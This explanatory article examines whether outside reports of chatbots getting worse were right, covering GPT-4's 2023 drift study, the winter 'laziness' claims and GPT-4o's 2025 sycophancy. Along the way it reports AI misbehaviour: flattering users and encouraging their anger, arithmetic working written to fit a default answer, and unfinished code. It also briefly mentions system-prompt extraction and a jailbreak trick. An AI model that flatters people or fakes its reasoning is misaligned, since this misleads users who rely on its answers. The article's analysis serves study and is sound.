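# False alarms and contested outside reports of language model misbehaviour

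## How a chatbot can change, and how a report about it can be wrong

Since 2023, users and outside researchers have often claimed that a public chatbot had become worse, lazy or hostile. Some relied on faked screenshots or weak tests. Others were right, occasionally for a reason nobody had guessed, and several disputes are still open. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three of its own changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. By contrast, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that people judged unchanged models more harshly month after month.

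Users may complain that a chatbot has got worse because it has, or because they now expect more of it. To tell the difference, one needs some knowledge of what they were talking to, and that is usually more than one thing. Here, a *false alarm* is a report of misbehaviour that someone fabricated or that rests on a mistake about what happened. A *contested report* is one whose authenticity, cause or meaning people still dispute.

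### What sits under one product name

The core of a chatbot is its *weights*, the numbers that the model learns in two stages of training. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 essay about a widely shared test of OpenAI's GPT-4, the first stage (pre-training) takes months for the largest models, and developers never repeat it for a given model. Pre-training supplies the model's abilities but produces only a very good autocomplete. The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the autocomplete into something that chats and declines certain requests. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and developers do it regularly. Both stages change the same weights, so a newly fine-tuned model has different weights from the old one even though they share a pre-trained base.

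A chatbot's behaviour depends on its weights and also on its *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which the model processes before the user's message. A developer can rewrite the system prompt without retraining the model.

The *serving layer* is the hardware and software that run the model and turn its probabilities into text. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists three parts of this layer that can change while the weights stay fixed: the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the logic that picks each word.

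The last part that can change is the *harness*, the program around a model that manages its tools, memory and settings. Claude Code is one example. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, points out in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. One such setting is reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepts six levels, from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. If a product switched from sending "high" to sending "low", its users would notice even though the model's weights had not changed.

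OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the clearest documented case of a chatbot's weights and system prompt changing separately. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newly fine-tuned version under the same name, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. Late on Sunday, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to reduce this sycophancy but kept the new weights. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o on the Wednesday, the Saturday and very early on the Monday would have used three different combinations of weights and system prompt under one name.

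OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle, and that it had put too little in its release notes. That comes close to a *silent change*, in which a vendor changes a model or product without telling users. OpenAI had made similar updates before. It counted five major ones to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new fine-tuning.

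### Snapshots and aliases

Developers who call a model from their own programs can often choose between two kinds of name. A *snapshot* name refers to a dated version that the vendor says will not change. An *alias* is a name that the vendor can point at a new version. In 2023, OpenAI's `gpt-4` was an alias for the latest version of GPT-4, while `gpt-4-0314` was a snapshot. In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum quotes the company's original promise about snapshots: "we won't make changes that impact the outputs."

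Aliases and snapshots are easy to confuse. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the snapshot `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates from its names with that generation. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these dateless names move to newer versions. The older aliases did move. Anthropic said in its *Models overview* that it would switch them to each new snapshot, typically within a week of its release, so a developer using one could get a different model without changing any code.

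People who use a chatbot in an app mostly get a model that can change while its name stays the same. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 28 May 2026 and kept the name. OpenAI's catalogue for developers, *Models*, includes an entry called "Chat Latest" that points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. When Chen and colleagues sorted the 129 models in their data, they set aside 23 names, including `gemini-pro` and `claude-1`, because the model behind the name could change.

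A snapshot does not guarantee that a model's behaviour will stay the same. Anthropic promises fixed weights and configuration, but warns that updates to its infrastructure occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. It adds that such an update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to act differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* uses stronger wording, offering snapshots "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". But according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI also warns developers that identical requests may get slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a code called `system_fingerprint` to help them track such changes. Chen and colleagues note that a vendor could also serve a fixed version with a new system prompt or a new limit on answer length. A complainant who used a snapshot has therefore ruled out little besides new weights, and even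 that depends on taking the vendor's word.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

A chatbot will usually answer the same question differently on different tries, even when every layer is frozen. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text.

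Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example, in which a customer-service model reads a refund request and can take one of four next steps. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of each step is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of step $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how widely the draws spread. A low temperature concentrates them on the favourite.

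| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the model denies about one request in fifty. If a hundred customers send the same message, there is roughly an 85% chance that at least one of them gets a denial. That customer can post a genuine screenshot, and nearly everyone who tries to repeat the result will reply that the assistant works fine. The table also shows how a change outside the weights can look like a change in the model. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes denials four times as common, even though the model's scores stay the same. And because the model continues from the text it has already generated, an unlikely token sampled early on can change the rest of the answer.

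A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

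The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. The answer one person gets therefore depends, very slightly, on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

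*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this noise hardly affected tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the next token is less certain. The noise can also add up over a whole test. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tasks, at temperature 0, varied by double-digit percentages between runs. If someone runs a benchmark once in March and once in June, noise alone may explain a five-point drop.

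### Capability and behaviour

A model's *capability* is what it can do under some prompt. Its *behaviour* is what it does under a given prompt. Suppose a model cannot tell prime numbers from composite ones and simply answers "prime" every time. On a test made up only of primes it scores 100%. Now some light fine-tuning shifts its habitual answer to "composite". The score drops to zero, yet the model is exactly as bad at arithmetic as it was before. Something close to this happened between two versions of GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*

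The distinction between capability and behaviour can sound like an excuse, and it often makes no practical difference to users. People work to find prompts that suit a model. When its behaviour shifts, those prompts may stop doing the job even though the model has lost no capability, and it is little help to hear that the model still has the ability but needs new wording.

### Six ways a report can turn out

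The first possibility is that the report is *fabricated*, and no model ever wrote the text. A screenshot is weak evidence against this, since anyone can edit a web page's text in their browser before taking one. A shared chat link, which opens a conversation the user has published on the vendor's own site, is far stronger evidence, and so are the vendor's logs. Failing to reproduce the output does little to show that it was fabricated. An answer that turns up 8 times in 1,000, like "New York City" above, has only about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in twenty tries.

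Sometimes the text is real but the reporter has credited it to the wrong model or setting, which is an honest mistake but still a false alarm. The words may come from a different version, from another company's harness, or from a conversation in which the user had earlier asked for a villain's voice. Checking for this requires the full input: the exact model name, the system prompt, the effort level, the preceding messages, and anything the product pulled in from memory. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two people who type the same words into a product with memory or search are often sending the model different text.

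If the right model did produce the text under the stated conditions, the remaining question is how often it does so. To measure a *real but rare* output, testers need to run the prompt many times and count how often the output appears. A rare output can still do harm, because a popular chatbot answers so many people that a one-in-a-thousand reply will reach plenty of them. A claim that the chatbot has changed also needs a count from before the supposed change, which is often impossible to get afterwards. In 2023, for example, OpenAI kept its old snapshots available for only a few months.

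A report can also give the wrong explanation for real misbehaviour. During the GPT-4o episode, Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted what he said was the system prompt of the flattering version. He compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI later attributed the flattery to several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had also edited the system prompt that weekend as a stopgap, so a difference between the two prompts couldn't by itself identify the cause. Identifying it would require an experiment that changes one layer, such as the system prompt, and keeps the others fixed. Outsiders can seldom run such an experiment on another company's product.

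A report counts as *confirmed* when repeated tests on known versions support it, or when the vendor publishes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why. Even then, the cause may be less certain than the behaviour. For example, GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 is undisputed, but the explanation for it relies on OpenAI's own account, which the company called an early assessment.

The rest are *unresolved*, and these are the contested reports. In 2023 a rumour spread that OpenAI had deliberately degraded GPT-4 to save on computing costs. OpenAI denied it, and many who believed the rumour took the denial as gaslighting. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* concluded that the test then circulating offered no evidence for the rumour, and that nobody outside OpenAI could be sure whether any of it was true. A log of which weights OpenAI served on which days would help a lot in answering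 the question, but only OpenAI could produce one.

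## Spring and summer 2023: the claim that GPT-4 had got worse

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by early June some users thought it had got worse. Futurism quoted a 3 June post on OpenAI's developer forum in which a user compared the change to driving a Ferrari for a month and then a beaten-up old pickup. On 14 June another user described "a steady degradation of the responses" over the previous few days. The Daily Dot quoted a Reddit user who asked that month, "Is GPT-4 becoming lazy? Or is it me?" DailyAI reported that Peter Yang, a product lead at the games company Roblox, thought the quality of GPT-4's writing had dropped.

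Users soon had theories about the cause. Some believed the rumour about computing costs, and a Twitter user quoted in DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* suspected a ploy to sell subscriptions. On 12 July, Business Insider reported that GPT-4 had become "lazier and dumber" and linked this to a "radical redesign". According to VentureBeat's *No, OpenAI did not make GPT-4 dumber, says product leader*, that report prompted OpenAI to respond, and its vice president of product denied the charge the next day. Business Insider's *OpenAI executive says the company hasn't 'made GPT-4 dumber'* (2023) largely accepted the denial and joked that this time the customer was wrong.

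Up to then both sides had only impressions and assurances to go on. The first widely read numbers came on 18 July.

### The March and June snapshots

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The three computer scientists, two at Stanford and one at Berkeley, sent each snapshot the same questions through OpenAI's API, using the default system prompt and a low temperature of 0.1.

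This was a sensible way to find out whether two dated models differ, but the researchers didn't test the ChatGPT app, which many of the complainants were using. Most retellings left out this limit. The Ferrari driver had also posted his complaint ten days before 13 June, the date OpenAI used to name the June snapshot (`gpt-4-0613`). Either OpenAI had already put a similar model into ChatGPT, or his complaint had another cause.

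The first version of the paper covered maths problems, sensitive questions, code and visual puzzles. The maths test, which became famous, consisted of 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. GPT-4 got 488 right in March and 12 in June, a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8% over the same period.

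### Five hundred numbers, all of them prime

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied almost at once with *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil (2023). The first reader comments date from 19 July. Narayanan and Kapoor's main finding was that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which the paper had not done. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these prime too, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. In their view, none of the four models could tell primes from composites, and each had a default guess. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the data it used for fine-tuning after March, but Kapoor later speculated to Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it might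 have contained fewer primes and more composites, which would have changed GPT-4's default answer from prime to composite.

The effect of a default guess is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the share of primes that a model correctly calls prime, and $c$ the share of composites that it correctly calls composite. On a test made up only of primes, its accuracy is $p$. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

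$$\frac{p + c}{2}$$

If a model switches from always answering "prime" ($p = 1$, $c = 0$) to always answering "composite" ($p = 0$, $c = 1$), its score on the all-prime test falls from 100% to 0%. Its score on the balanced test stays at 50%.

In a revised version dated 31 October 2023, Chen and colleagues kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chen and colleagues kept the lower figures in a shorter paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, which they presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The Harvard Data Science Review published the full study in 2024 (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*).

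The revised paper also breaks the answers down by type, in percentages that can be converted to counts. In March GPT-4 got 488 of the 500 primes and 352 of the 500 composites right. In June it got 12 primes and 499 composites right, and called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite (the paper's text gives 99.7%, but its own figures add up to 98.7%). Its June score of 51.1% is therefore close to the 50% it would have got by always answering "composite". Chen and colleagues acknowledge the June model's strong bias towards "composite" and cite Narayanan and Kapoor for a similar finding.

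### Why 84% is harder to explain

The March version could not have scored 84% by always giving the same answer. A model that always answered "prime" would have got every composite wrong, and the March version got 352 of them right. But Narayanan and Kapoor had found that the same version answered "prime" for nearly every composite. At first sight, one of the two teams must have made a mistake.

The likely explanation is that the two groups used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and threw out any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew their composites from the whole range, and about 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they are composite.

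A model that used only this shortcut would answer "composite" if the number was even or ended in 5, and "prime" otherwise. On the balanced test, it would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right, for an overall accuracy of roughly 84%.

| Who is answering | 500 primes | Balanced 1,000 | Narayanan and Kapoor's 500 composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 100% |
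| Last digit only, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 84% | 0% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | close to 0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | close to 100% |

The rule in the third row matches the March model on all three tests, so the model's 84% is compatible with a very modest ability. GPT-4 may not have been following that rule, since other mixtures of skill and guesswork could give the same totals. Adding a check for divisibility by 3, which only requires adding up the digits, would have raised the score to about 91%.

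Narayanan and Kapoor thought the March model was mostly pretending to do arithmetic. When asked whether 19997 was prime, it listed every prime up to 139 as a possible factor, then stated that none divided the number, without testing any of them. Chen and colleagues inspected the model's reasoning for eight randomly chosen numbers and judged it mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven cases. When they asked about 19997 again, the model wrote out a quotient for each division.

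One of their own examples, however, supports the sceptics. For 4323, the March model wrote that dividing by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder". The quotient is correct, but there is no remainder. They point this out, but the model repeated the mistake a few lines later, claiming that dividing by 11 gives 393 with a remainder. It had found two factors, rejected both as factors, and concluded that the number was prime. This looks more like working written to fit the model's usual answer than like poor division. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the line between carrying out a check and pretending to is unclear, and eight transcripts are too few to show how often the model did either.

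### The lost response to "think step by step"

The critique does not affect one finding. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning when told to think step by step, but in June it answered straight away despite the instruction. Its average reply to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change themselves.

The instruction is a standard technique called *chain-of-thought prompting*. It can help because the model writes down intermediate results and can use them in the next step. Chen and colleagues measured the technique's effect by asking the same questions with and without it.

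They also added a second maths task, on which a default guess is right much less often. A number is *happy* if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$ and $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$. The task had 500 questions, each on how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, such as 7306 to 7311.

| GPT-4's accuracy | March, plain question | March, step by step | June, plain question | June, step by step |
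|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

On happy numbers, the instruction added 56.6 points in March and 3.2 in June. About a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number, so a model that always answered "1" would have scored around 33%. The June model gave that answer roughly three times in four and scored 35.2%, which is again close to the score of a constant guesser.

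The March score is much harder to explain away than it was for primes. Repeating a single answer would be right no more than about a third of the time, and there is no shortcut like checking the last digit. The model scored only 27% when it answered directly, so it cannot have been reciting a memorised list, or at least not one it could use without writing out steps. Those steps accounted for its higher score. With this prompt, the March version could solve a kind of problem that the June version got wrong about two times in three.

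The happy-number result is better evidence of a decline than the famous prime-number result, though far fewer people heard about it. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost the ability to count happy numbers. The June model's replies to these questions averaged ten characters, so it never attempted the calculation, and the paper doesn't establish whether it could have counted them correctly with the right prompt. In the slides for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that there was no evidence of lost capability, and that people now needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out.

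The usual advice at the time was to type "think step by step", and someone who followed it would have got worse answers to this kind of question from the June snapshot.

### What happened on the other tasks

The revised paper covers eight tasks. Its results, rounded to whole percentages, are as follows.

| Task and measure | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
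|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 1,000 | 84% | 51% | 50% | 76% |
| Happy numbers, correct | 500 | 84% | 35% | 31% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 100 | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Opinion survey, answered | 1,506 | 98% | 22% | 94% | 97% |
| Questions needing several look-ups, exact match | 7,405 | 1% | 38% | 23% | 14% |
| Code, accepted as submitted | 50 | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
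| US medical exam, correct | 340 | 87% | 82% | 54% | 55% |
| Visual puzzles, exact match | 467 | 25% | 27% | 11% | 14% |

The code result drew almost as much criticism as the prime number result. The researchers took 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and sent each answer straight to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's acceptance rate fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the paper checked only whether the code would run, not whether it was correct. The June model had started putting three backquote marks before and after its code. These marks make code display neatly in a chat window, but the judge can't run a program that contains them.

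The objection is about half right. According to the paper, the judge accepted an answer only if it was valid Python and passed the site's tests, so wrong code would have failed. But correct code also failed if it had the marks around it, and the score did not separate the two kinds of failure. In the revised version, Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text and submitted the programs again. GPT-4's score stayed at 52% for March and rose from 10% to 70% for June. This suggests that the June model wrote better code than the March one, although it solved only nine more of the 50 problems, which could be luck.

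Chen and colleagues still count the change as a fault, because the prompt had asked for the code and nothing else. That is reasonable, since a program that ran GPT-4's output directly would have suddenly stopped working. Someone copying code out of a chat window, though, might not have noticed the change, or might have welcomed it.

Formatting can also make a model look as if it has improved. The biggest gain in the table, from 1% to 38%, was on questions that GPT-4 had to answer by searching Wikipedia through LangChain, a software framework. LangChain required replies in a fixed format, and the March model often failed to use it. In one case the model correctly concluded that two politicians were both Democrats, but LangChain returned an error because it couldn't parse the reply. Formatting is as much a reason for caution about this gain as about the fall in the code score.

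The same problem affects the paper's broader claim that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In one test, the researchers told it to answer yes or no in square brackets, and scored its compliance at 99.5% in March and 0.5% in June. The June model did put its answer in brackets, but it capitalised the first letter of the word, and the scoring counted that as a failure. Other results are harder to dismiss. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in response to sensitive questions, GPT-4 obeyed 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. It also became worse at following some pairs of instructions. Its success at removing quotation marks while adding a comma to each word fell by 24 percentage points, though it could do each task separately about as well as in March.

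Several of the remaining changes are matters of taste. In June GPT-4 refused more of the sensitive questions and explained its refusals less. A well-known trick for getting round its restrictions also worked less often, with GPT-4 directly answering 31% of the disguised questions, down from 78%. It mostly stopped offering opinions in surveys. When asked whether the United States would be more or less important in 30 years, the March model chose "less", while the June model replied that it had no personal opinions. OpenAI may well have wanted all of these changes, but a user who preferred straight answers could reasonably have called them a decline.

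Chance can't explain the largest of these shifts, but the paper contains only one real check of how much answers vary by chance. Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these reruns as the closest published counterpart to its own test of how far a measurement moves when nothing has changed, and adds that the researchers never stated how small a change their study could detect. Later researchers have developed better statistical tests for distinguishing real changes from chance.

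*ChatLog* (2023), a parallel project, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 existing benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals, partly because comparing a few fixed versions can miss changes in between. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, below 5%, on common benchmarks. GPT-4's score on the medical exam also fell by less than five points, but 12.2% of its answers differed between March and June. The newer version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, so many users could see their answers change even though the average score barely moved.

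### How the press retold the study

Most people learned of the study from a headline or a tweet. On 19 July a Twitter user called Santiago wrote that GPT-4 was "getting worse over time, not better", and that the evidence had been anecdotal until then, "But now we know." DailyAI reported that the tweet had 5.4 million views. Digital Trends embedded it in *Study shows a downturn in OpenAI's GPT-4 response quality* and repeated the counts of 488 and 12. In *Stanford Scientists Find That Yes, ChatGPT Is Getting Stupider*, Al-Sibai presented the paper as a rebuttal of OpenAI's executives.

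Some of the retellings were wrong about what the researchers had done. In *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that GPT-4 had recognised 17077 as a prime 97.6% of the times it was asked. The number 17077 was only the example printed in the paper, and the percentage covered 500 different numbers. This mistake hides the flaw in the test, because a reader who thinks it used a single number has no reason to ask whether all the numbers were prime.

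VentureBeat's *Not just in your head, ChatGPT's behavior is changing, say AI researchers* made the same kind of mistake with the code test. It reported that performance on a question about summing integers had fallen by 42% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-3.5. Those figures are the falls in the acceptance rate across all 50 programming problems, and the sum was the sample problem shown in the paper. The article presented a change in formatting as a failure at arithmetic. It also reported that accuracy on primes had dropped "a dramatic 95.2%", but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

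DW wrote that the study backed up the users' claims and that both models had got "substantially worse over time". In the paper that phrase applies only to some tasks, and the same sentence adds that the models had improved on others. GPT-3.5's gain on primes was nearly as large as GPT-4's fall, but it didn't fit a story about ChatGPT getting worse. Business Insider quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, as saying that the paper didn't explain "why the degradation in abilities is happening". He was right that the paper gave no cause, but he assumed that the models' abilities had degraded.

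The doubts did get some coverage. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported Narayanan's objection to the code test on 20 July, and added that Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI's head of developer relations, had tweeted that the team was aware of the reports. But the correction was harder to fit in a headline than "98% to 2%", because it took several paragraphs about prime numbers and backquotes to explain.

The researchers' claims were more modest than the headlines. James Zou told Confino that the paper's main message was that "these large language model drifts do happen". *Drift* here means a change over time in how a service behaves. He thought that tuning a model to improve it on some tasks could have unintended consequences for others. He told Scientific American that fine-tuning was like gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere, and that it was very difficult to tell whether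 GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. Matei Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the researchers weren't suggesting that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose.

The paper's first version made the result easy to misread by presenting the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% as a measure of mathematical skill. Testing a few hundred composite numbers would have exposed the problem before publication. To their credit, the researchers had released their questions and the models' answers, which let two outsiders find the flaw within about a day. They then fixed the test and kept the less dramatic result.

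Some critics of the study agreed with its criticism of secrecy. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. But in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (2023), he repeated his comment to the news site Ars Technica that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways.

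On the day Willison posted this, OpenAI updated a blog post to acknowledge that most of its metrics had improved but performance on some tasks might have got worse. Scientific American noted that the company hadn't released benchmark results for every update. If OpenAI had published a short notice in June saying that GPT-4 would now put formatting marks around code and might skip its reasoning on yes-or-no questions, developers could have adjusted their prompts the same day. Instead, they had to infer these changes five weeks later from a preprint that also gave the false impression that the model had lost the ability to identify prime numbers.

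## Winter 2023–24: the claim that GPT-4 had become lazy

Some users had already called GPT-4 lazy in the summer of 2023. That winter laziness became the main complaint, and it meant specifically that the model left work unfinished. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* reports that developers complained of incomplete code in November and December. A typical example was a function that contained only the comment "implement method here". Ethan Mollick thought the complaints might be true. His impression, CIO Dive reported, was that GPT-4 could still do a task but would prompt the user to do it.

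People also used the word "lazy" for other faults. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) quotes a Reddit user who asked for three or four sentences and got ten, which is nearly the opposite problem.

Many of the complaints followed OpenAI's developer event on 6 November, when the company released a preview of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo (`gpt-4-1106-preview`). OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in December. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, the company wrote that the behaviour wasn't intentional and that "we're looking into fixing it". It also said it had not updated the model since 11 November, which did not rule out a change on or before that date. In another post, which CIO Dive summarised, OpenAI explained that a model might get worse on only some prompts, which made such faults hard to detect.

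Semafor pointed out that a lazier chatbot would save OpenAI money. This suggestion was similar to the summer's rumour about computing costs and had no more evidence to support it.

### The "winter break" test

Some users suggested that GPT-4 might have picked up a habit of doing less work in December from the writing of people who do the same. ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date, so the model had the information it would need to follow that pattern.

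On 11 December Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested the idea through the API. He used one coding prompt, which asked for a machine-learning task without the usual libraries, and two system prompts, one giving a date in May and the other a date in December. He collected 477 answers for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a gap of about 5%. He reported a p-value (the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the date made no difference) below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

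This was a better design than comparing ChatGPT's behaviour in May and December, since only the date changed and not the model. The press soon overstated the result. Saleem's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* reported the character counts as token counts, which by his own conversion rate would make the average answer over 3,000 words long.

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, couldn't reproduce the result. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports his objection that Lynch's t-test was invalid because the answer lengths were not normally distributed. Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and found no statistical difference. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* nevertheless reported that others had independently reproduced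 Lynch's results.

### Does it matter that the lengths weren't normal?

Probably not. A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the amount that the gap would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment:

$$t = \frac{\text{gap}}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers per month and $s$ is the standard deviation of their lengths, a measure of spread. The p-value is accurate only if the average lengths follow a bell curve. By the central limit theorem, averages of large samples come close to one even when the distribution of individual lengths is lopsided.

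Suppose the lengths were as lopsided as an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a few very long ones. An exponential distribution has a skewness, the standard measure of lopsidedness, of 2, and a bell curve has a skewness of 0. Averaging $n$ answers divides the skewness by $\sqrt{n}$, which leaves about 0.09 for 477 answers and 0.22 for 80. Subtracting one month's average from the other's cancels most of the remaining skewness, because both groups are lopsided in the same direction.

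A p-value as small as Lynch's is only approximate, because the bell curve is least accurate far out in its tails, but the true value would have to be more than 200,000 times larger to reach the usual 5% threshold. Zaharia, who had worked on the summer's drift study, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". The difference was small, as he said, but chance is a poor explanation for a 5% gap with 477 answers in each group.

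### Were Arawjo's samples large enough?

*Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a second-hand summary by Ximalaya Technology Team, describes a failed replication with 80 answers for each month and a p-value of about 0.089. The summary doesn't name the person who ran the replication, but he was very probably Arawjo, because he used ChainForge, a prompt-testing program that Arawjo created. He reportedly went up to 240 samples.

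Whether those numbers were enough depends on the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Calculating it requires the standard deviation, which can be worked out from the other numbers in Lynch's post. His p-value corresponds to a $t$ of about 5.2, so

$$s = \frac{212}{5.2\sqrt{2/477}} \approx 630 \text{ characters}$$

The chance of getting a significant result with $n$ answers per month is then approximately

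$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\text{true gap}}{630\sqrt{2/n}} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at 5%. The calculation assumes a two-sided test, the same spread in both months, and a replication that used Lynch's prompt and settings. It also assumes that the true gap is known. Lynch's data are compatible with anything from about 132 to 292 characters (a 95% confidence interval), so the table includes the lower end of that range.

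| Answers per month | Power if the true gap is 212 characters | Power if it is 132 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 57% | 26% |
| 120 | 74% | 37% |
| 240 | 96% | 63% |
| 477 | over 99% | 90% |

With 80 answers per month, Arawjo had little better than an even chance of finding the effect, even if it was exactly as large as Lynch had measured. He would have needed about 140 per month for the 80% chance that researchers usually aim for. A test that doesn't assume normally distributed data wouldn't have helped much, unless a few extreme lengths dominated the data.

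The p-value of 0.089 also contradicts Lynch's result less than it seems to. If December's answers were again shorter, and their lengths in characters had the same spread, that p-value corresponds to a gap of around 170 characters. The confidence interval would run from −27 to 367, which includes both zero and Lynch's figure, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no difference.

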